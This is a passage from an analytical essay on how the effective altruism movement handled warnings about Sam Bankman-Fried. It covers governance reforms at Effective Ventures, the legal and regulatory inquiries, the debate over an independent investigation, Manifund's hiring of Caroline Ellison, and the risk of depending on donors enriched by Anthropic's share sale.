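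These people have an obvious interest in defending the movement, but outsiders can check much of what they say about its variety and lack of a leader. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole movement is a cult, but it is less reassuring about smaller groups inside it. One of them, Leverage Research, became very controlling, and Brennan's interviewees insisted that it had no single wrongdoer. Olvera also credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell's recommendations. That is an excellent reason to support those charities, but it doesn't show that the movement treats its members well.

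### What the comparison explains

The table gives rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them up or down a step.

| Feature | Wider movement | Professional network | FTX circle in the Bahamas | Leverage Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant leader | No | No | Yes | No single wrongdoer |
| All-embracing belief | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Demands on time or money | Light for most | Often heavy on time | Heavy on time | Heavy on time |
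| Control of what members hear | None | Little | Little | Moderate |
| Pressure to reveal private thoughts | None | None known | None known | Strong |
| Difficulty of leaving | Low | High for some careers | High once involved in the fraud | High for some |

The wider movement does not much resemble a cult by either Lifton's list or Lalich's. The professional network is hard to leave, as a cult is, but so are academia and other small professions where a few people control the jobs. The FTX circle comes closest, because it had a dominant leader, a shared home and a mission. Still, none of its known members seems to have lost touch with the outside world in the way Lalich describes.

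Much of the remaining resemblance to a cult has a simpler explanation. At Heaven's Gate, the rules became stricter as doubters left, because fewer people remained to resist. Something similar may have happened at Alameda after the 2018 walkout, but Hirschman's account of exit explains it without a theory of cults. A researcher might also hide her doubts about a donor because she depends on grants, even if she does not think he is infallible.

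The comparison with cults is more useful when it concerns belief. Lalich and McLaren write in *Transcendent Belief System* that the belief system, more than the leader, typically attracts followers and keeps them loyal. Most of Brennan's interviewees also thought beliefs, not only isolation or manipulation, were central to what went wrong. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he recovered from depression. They concluded that helping him was worth almost any amount of time, money or emotional energy.

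The Black Lotus followers' reasoning closely resembles the calculation that favours silence about a donor who has promised $25 billion. In both cases people weigh a large, uncertain future benefit against present harm, and the person promising the benefit strongly influences how large it seems. But the Black Lotus followers were giving rather than receiving, so financial dependence cannot explain their loyalty. At FTX, both money and belief gave people reason to be loyal to Bankman-Fried, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

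A movement that stopped relying on large donors could still protect someone it shouldn't, because members may think a leader's work is too important to interrupt. Some rationalists reportedly brushed aside stories of sexual misconduct for this reason.

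## Reforms after FTX and whether members now speak more freely

In December 2021, eleven months before FTX collapsed, Carla Zoe Cremer asked effective altruists to rely less on large donors. In her forum post about the reception of *Democratising Risk*, she asked the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work, make its funding decisions more transparent and give ordinary members some say in them. Whistleblower protection helps at the third stage of a warning, which is telling someone who can act. Relying less on a few donors helps at the fourth stage too, because a charity that can replace a donor has less to lose by investigating him.

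Another critique, *Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, faults Effective Ventures (EV), the charity group that housed CEA, for repeatedly giving grants to itself, including $177,000 in July 2021 for its Centre for the Governance of AI. It calls for EV to split into independent organisations. EV announced in December 2023 that it would do so, partly because a lawsuit against one project put all the others at risk.

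### What Effective Ventures changed

By November 2022 EV consisted of a British and an American charity, which together housed about a dozen projects and had a budget of more than $100 million. Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer board members made the decisions that managers would normally make. EV's only in-house lawyer had started that July. Some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

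The table matches EV's main reforms with the four stages of noticing, believing, telling and acting.

| Reform | What changed | Stage it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards and management | Both charities hired chief executives, and every board member from 2022 has left | 4: acting | People who know the movement well enough to serve often have ties within it |
| Donor checks | EV checks anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000 | 1: noticing | The screening tool mostly finds people already in legal trouble |
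| Financial controls | Projects must hold reserves and follow clearer rules on spending | 4: acting, since losing a donor does less damage | They reveal nothing about the donor |
| Whistleblowing policy | Staff have several people to contact and anonymous forms that go to the boards | 3: telling | EV cannot promise complete confidentiality |
| Conflicts of interest | Board members declare their interests in writing and again at each vote | 4: acting | It relies on members to declare them |

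EV used to choose board members largely for their familiarity with philosophy and effective altruism. It now gives more weight to operational experience and integrity, and contacts candidates' former colleagues as well as the referees they suggest. If CEA had contacted Bankman-Fried's former colleagues after the 2018 walkout, it would probably have heard the complaints about him. Robinson, who ran EV's American charity from January 2023 and now runs CEA, thinks EV and many similar organisations had put too much weight on value alignment and too little on expertise.

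But a new board is not necessarily evidence of reform. Some board members left because of burnout, or because their ties to FTX kept them out of too many discussions. At least one resigned because she thought the movement was not reforming enough. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* criticises Robinson for telling Washington Post readers that CEA had reformed its governance by replacing leaders on the board and the staff. It quotes Oliver Habryka, the former grant evaluator, as saying that he had asked repeatedly and knew of no staff member dismissed over FTX.

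The donor checks are only partly new. In 2021, CEA announced a threshold of $20,000 a year, which was lower than EV's new one. EV had a policy too, but Robinson does not know how much effort anyone put into it.

Passing such a check is also weak evidence that a donor is honest. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 large donors are fraudsters, and 5 of them have a legal record that the screening tool can find. EV turns those 5 away. Of the 995 who pass, 15 are fraudsters, so the chance that any one donor is a fraudster has fallen only from 2% to 1.5%. Robinson doubts that the new checks would have caught FTX and thinks that catching it would have required at least a financial audit by experts.

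EV has also become more willing to refuse money because of doubts about a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. This change is more relevant to the 2018 complaints, which mostly raised doubts about character. EV keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept, and at least one project has decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. By late 2024, however, EV had not returned any donation over such concerns, and some fundraisers did not know all the names on the list.

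The whistleblowing policy is now easier to find, and staff can choose a contact by gender and by how involved they are in effective altruism. British staff can also get independent advice. These changes should help someone who has a concern but doesn't know whom to tell, though they help less when the people who receive a document misunderstand it.

That happened at CEA with the document about a colleague's rape, which staff received a few weeks after Robinson publicly described the reforms. CEA has since hired a new HR manager and begun training staff, though Robinson thinks it naive to expect conventional training to solve every problem.

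### The Mintz and Charity Commission inquiries

Shortly after FTX collapsed, EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates* that the investigation found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation and had spent 11 years in the prosecutors' office that later convicted Bankman-Fried, confirmed this in a comment. He added that the three cooperating witnesses at the trial said only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

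Halperin also praised EV's people for their "genuine commitment and dedication to the EA mission", which was unlikely to reassure anyone who already doubted the independence of a firm that EV was paying. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

EV published no further findings, saying that more detail could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. The one published finding is reassuring, but hardly anyone had accused EV's leaders of knowing about the fraud. Members mostly wanted to know what the leaders had done about the 2018 complaints and the July 2022 Slack message. The public cannot tell whether Mintz asked about these.

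EV also agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Commenters on Robinson's announcement calculated that this was about 90% of everything EV had received from FTX-related sources. The other 10% came in 2018 and 2019, when former colleagues were warning leaders about Bankman-Fried.

The regulator for England and Wales opened its own inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money after the collapse. It was more critical of what came before:

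- One trustee ran the FTX Foundation and another advised the Future Fund, so it was unclear at any given time whether they were acting for the charity or the foundation.
- New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX went bankrupt.
- Neither trustees nor employees had formal training on what counted as a conflict.
- The charity had financial policies, but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew.

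The Charity Commission nevertheless found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over FTX's money, or of a trustee acting against the charity's interests. This finding carries some weight because the regulator could demand documents from the charity and from third parties. But a charity that does not ask trustees to declare conflicts will have fewer records of them for a regulator to find. In *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry*, EV's British charity welcomed the regulator's recognition of its improvements, while a commenter had "a slightly less rosy picture" and pointed to the findings on conflicts.

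The regulator was examining one charity's assets and governance, so it had no reason to decide whether the movement's leaders should have vouched for Bankman-Fried after hearing from his former colleagues.

### The dispute over a public inquiry

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of EV's American charity in 2023 but did not publicly explain why until April 2024. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), she wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the movement to FTX. She said that after the fraud came out, they were "uninterested in reforms or investigations". She wanted someone outside the movement to investigate these mistakes and publish the results. She also wanted effective altruists to settle who leads the movement, if anyone, and what those people are responsible for.

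Kagan did not name the leaders or describe the warning signs, so outsiders cannot check her account. But as a board member she had seen how EV responded to the crisis, and she supported some of what it did, including repaying the money and splitting up. She had planned to explain her resignation in 2023, then decided that doing so would be very hard on her and change nothing. If a board member felt that way after the collapse, a junior employee could easily have felt the same.

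Around the same time, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether anyone was being paid to investigate how the movement had handled Bankman-Fried. In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (Bensinger, 2024), he did not blame ordinary members for missing a fraud that investors had also missed, but he thought they could have spread word of the Alameda walkout more widely. He wanted facts before anyone accepted or assigned blame. He later noted that effective altruists had spent hundreds of hours on criticism contests but had not paid a single investigator.

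Bensinger then spoke to someone involved in the movement's response to the collapse, and published that person's explanation:

- Leaders were exceptionally busy, and an even-handed inquiry into several organisations would have been hard to set up.
- Law firms were poorly suited to the kind of inquiry that would help.
- Lawyers were telling people not to discuss FTX, and some past meetings were confidential.
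- A court might force an investigator to hand over what people had said in private.
- Many leaders thought they already knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting.

This person did not think leaders were mainly trying to protect anyone's reputation. Bensinger vouched for the person's honesty and became less suspicious as a result. He also corrected his earlier claim that Mintz had looked only at legal risk, since its inquiry had probably been somewhat broader. The explanation is second-hand and anonymous, but plausible. Its last point is the least satisfactory, because members could not tell what information the leaders thought they had.

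A commenter on Bensinger's post guessed that a proper inquiry would take about 100 interviews and a year of one person's work. The commenter thought nobody considered the inquiry their job, and that whoever did it would have to criticise powerful people.

Some members doubted that an inquiry would teach them much. A commenter on *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* compared the movement to a bank that relies on its executives hearing rumours to detect fraud, when it needs proper controls instead. The commenter suggested that companies founded to earn to give could adopt some of the safeguards that American law requires of listed companies. Another member objected that former colleagues had reported specific dishonesty they had seen themselves, which is much better evidence than rumour. This member also wanted to know whether any leader had argued that Bankman-Fried might be dishonest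 but was still worth backing.

Habryka agreed that rumours were a poor defence and gave that as a reason to investigate, because he thought leaders would keep relying on them until someone showed in detail how they had failed. The bank comparison is also incomplete. Audits help people notice fraud, but several warnings about Bankman-Fried reached senior people and went no further. An inquiry into what those people did could show whether they misunderstood the complaints, disbelieved them or assumed someone else was dealing with them.

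In October 2024, Robinson said he considered an inquiry unlikely to succeed and a poor use of money. He thought people would tell an investigator sensitive things only in confidence, so any public findings would be too vague to restore trust. He also thought sceptics would not believe an insider, and an outsider might misunderstand the community. Bensinger had argued that an investigator could keep some facts private and still publish an accurate outline.

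Robinson is probably right that no inquiry could settle everything, especially where people remember a 2018 conversation differently. But some questions could be answered without betraying confidences. CEA could say whether its trustees discussed Bankman-Fried in 2018 or 2019 and what they decided. The organisers of the leaders' Slack channel could say whether anybody followed up the July 2022 warning.

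Individual members have published their own reviews, but no independent public inquiry of the kind Kagan wanted seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Legal advice and the leaders' silence

In November 2022 EV began requiring its staff and board members to get approval before saying anything public about FTX. In February 2023 it narrowed the rule to comments on EV's legal structure and its relationship with FTX, which still covered much of what members wanted to hear about. By late 2024 the rule covered only EV's legal structure and the details and legal implications of the settlement.

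EV's lawyers feared that the bankruptcy estate would use a careless statement to demand more money. EV was also slow to work out basic facts, such as how much FTX money it still held and in which accounts. Because its projects shared two legal entities, a statement by MacAskill could have created legal risk for a charity that had no interest in discussing FTX.

When EV's managers pressed the lawyers to explain their reasoning, they often found the advice was broader than necessary. But they had little time to do this, and repeatedly underestimated how long the legal proceedings would last. Robinson is still unsure whether the policy was a mistake overall. He thinks it may have prevented unfair lawsuits, but that it also made what had happened much harder for members to understand and damaged their trust in leaders.

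Legal advice is a good explanation for the silence in 2023 but a weaker one for the silence after that. Mintz had finished its investigation by September 2023 and EV had settled with the estate by December, but MacAskill did not speak publicly in any detail until April 2024. EV's rule also did not apply to people at Open Philanthropy, although their own lawyers may have given them similar advice.

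### Trust since the collapse

Rethink Priorities, which regularly surveys effective altruists, asked about FTX in December 2022 and again about a year later. In the first survey, more than 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, though most still trusted its organisations. Between the two surveys, average satisfaction with the community fell from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10, and trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy also fell slightly. In the second survey, 46% wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it had, while 26% disagreed. About 41% thought the movement had a leadership vacuum, while 22% disagreed.

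These respondents chose to take part, and people who had left in disgust were probably less likely to answer, so the surveys are better evidence about those who stayed. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, after declines in 2023 and 2024. Some of those people may be newcomers who know little about FTX, so the increase does not necessarily mean that trust has returned.

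These figures don't measure whether members would report a leader. Someone who distrusts leaders may be more willing to criticise them, but may also expect a complaint to achieve nothing. A survey could ask members whom they would tell if they learned that a major donor was lying to lenders, and whether they would expect that person to investigate. People overestimate their own courage when answering such questions, but a change from one year to the next would still be informative.

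In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, the departing head of the team behind the movement's forum writes, "I no longer trust the community itself to be good at self-correcting". The remark is from a passage on how closely to manage online discussion, so it is only loosely relevant to complaints about leaders.

### Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison

On 11 September 2026, Manifund, a charity that runs a website for funding other people's projects, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had left prison after serving part of a two-year sentence. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) lists her in the byline as "Carol", the name she had used with Manifund's users for the previous two months. The charity's head, Austin Chen, gave several reasons for hiring her: he liked her writing, believed in redemption, and felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had paid for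 some of his early work. He also said she had built a tool that found transactions worth five or six figures that Manifund had recorded wrongly.

Chen apologised for the "minor deception" but stood by it, because he thought it fairly common for famous people to work under another name. Ellison said she had not wanted a public announcement before a trial period, in case Manifund let her go a month later. That explains the four weeks from 13 July until she became a full-time employee on 10 August, but not the month that followed. Donors who would have objected to her working on the charity's systems could not do so during those two months, because they did not know who she was.

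People objected within hours of learning about the decision. Cate Hall, writing under her own name, called it "truly terrible judgment" and expected it to harm other effective altruist organisations as well. Another commenter pointed out that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Chen marked both comments as liked.

Robinson then criticised the decision publicly as head of CEA. He believed in second chances, but thought Ellison had moved too quickly from prison to a job with influence over finances and philanthropy. Trust, he wrote, "has to be earned, not simply extended". He said a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA, whatever the effect on its reputation. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, including recruiting booths at its events, for the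 foreseeable future.

Austin Chen replied that CEA's response was "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its staff's lives harder. He did not reverse the decision.

The hiring also drew attention to Manifund's dispute with FTX's creditors. In 2022 the Future Fund gave $500,000 for a programme in which successful traders on Manifold, a prediction website, chose charities to donate to. The FTX estate sued Manifold in 2024, added Manifund to the suit in 2025, and now seeks at least $1,508,000, according to *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026). Piancey thought that hiring Ellison during the lawsuit called Chen's judgement into question.

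Chen said that Manifund had passed most of the grant on to charities and had offered to return what was left. He estimated Manifund's own unrestricted assets at about $400,000, roughly a quarter of what the estate is demanding. After a forum member set out several options, Chen said he would consider giving Manifund his own money to help resolve the case, if the community would then accept Ellison working there. He set up a public poll on the question.

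In this case people criticised a decision openly, some under their own names, and a central organisation acted on its own view of what was right. Robinson did not reduce the problem to public relations, as the July 2022 Slack message had. But criticising Manifund took much less courage than criticising Bankman-Fried would have. A jury had heard Ellison describe her crimes, so nobody had to decide whether to believe an accusation. She was also not anybody's donor. Few of Manifund's critics needed its money, since by Chen's estimate it moves about $10 million a year, compared with $1 billion to $10 billion for the whole movement. A harder test of whether members speak freely would be an unproven complaint about someone who funds CEA.

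### Money from Anthropic

Such a donor might come from Anthropic, the AI company behind the model Claude, which went public on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company now employs new billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. Torres had warned in September that the share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars, and used Bankman-Fried as the first example in the case against it. Torres considers Anthropic "basically an EA organization". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies any link to effective altruism, although eNCA describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days.

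The movement already depended heavily on one grantmaker. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted roughly $840 million in 2025, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. The article argues that much of the AI safety money supports a small, self-selecting community of researchers and activists. It notes that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading, and questions whether AI safety can still be short of money.

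People inside the movement have related worries. Chen thinks organisations in San Francisco have neglected ordinary donors in their rush to train AI safety researchers and "court the Anthropic $". A writer quoted in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* fears that more funding is making AI safety elitist, with people competing for grants, jobs, fellowships and places in group houses. Such competition would give them more reasons to keep quiet.

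The comparison with FTX is only partly fair. A listed company must publish audited accounts, and its employees can sell their shares and put the money elsewhere. Anthropic's wealth belongs to many people, so a charity that offends one of them can ask another. CEA has merged with EA Funds, partly to help diversify the movement's funding, but it has not yet shown how much difference the merger will make.

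Having many donors also protects a charity less if they all own the same shares. Suppose ten donors each have an independent 20% chance of losing most of their money over some period. The chance that at least five do is about 3%. If all ten owe their wealth to one company whose shares have a 20% chance of collapsing, the chance that they all lose most of their money together is 20%. Donors who work for the same company may also dislike the same criticism. A charity that wants to say Anthropic is behaving dangerously could upset most of its donors at once, even if none of them would threaten its funding.

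At least one employee has given up money to criticise the industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares vested, saying that AI companies were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere but accuses effective altruists of helping to orchestrate the publicity. That would not make Coxon's warning false, but it may mean that he, unlike Alameda's early staff, had a network ready to support him when he spoke up.

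Employees who want to report a danger without resigning now have some legal protection. A California law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and tell directors about reports at least once a quarter. These duties help at the fourth stage as well as the third, because they make it harder for managers to acknowledge a warning and then forget it. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Neither law was designed for researchers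 at small charities who have doubts about an AI company employee who funds their work.
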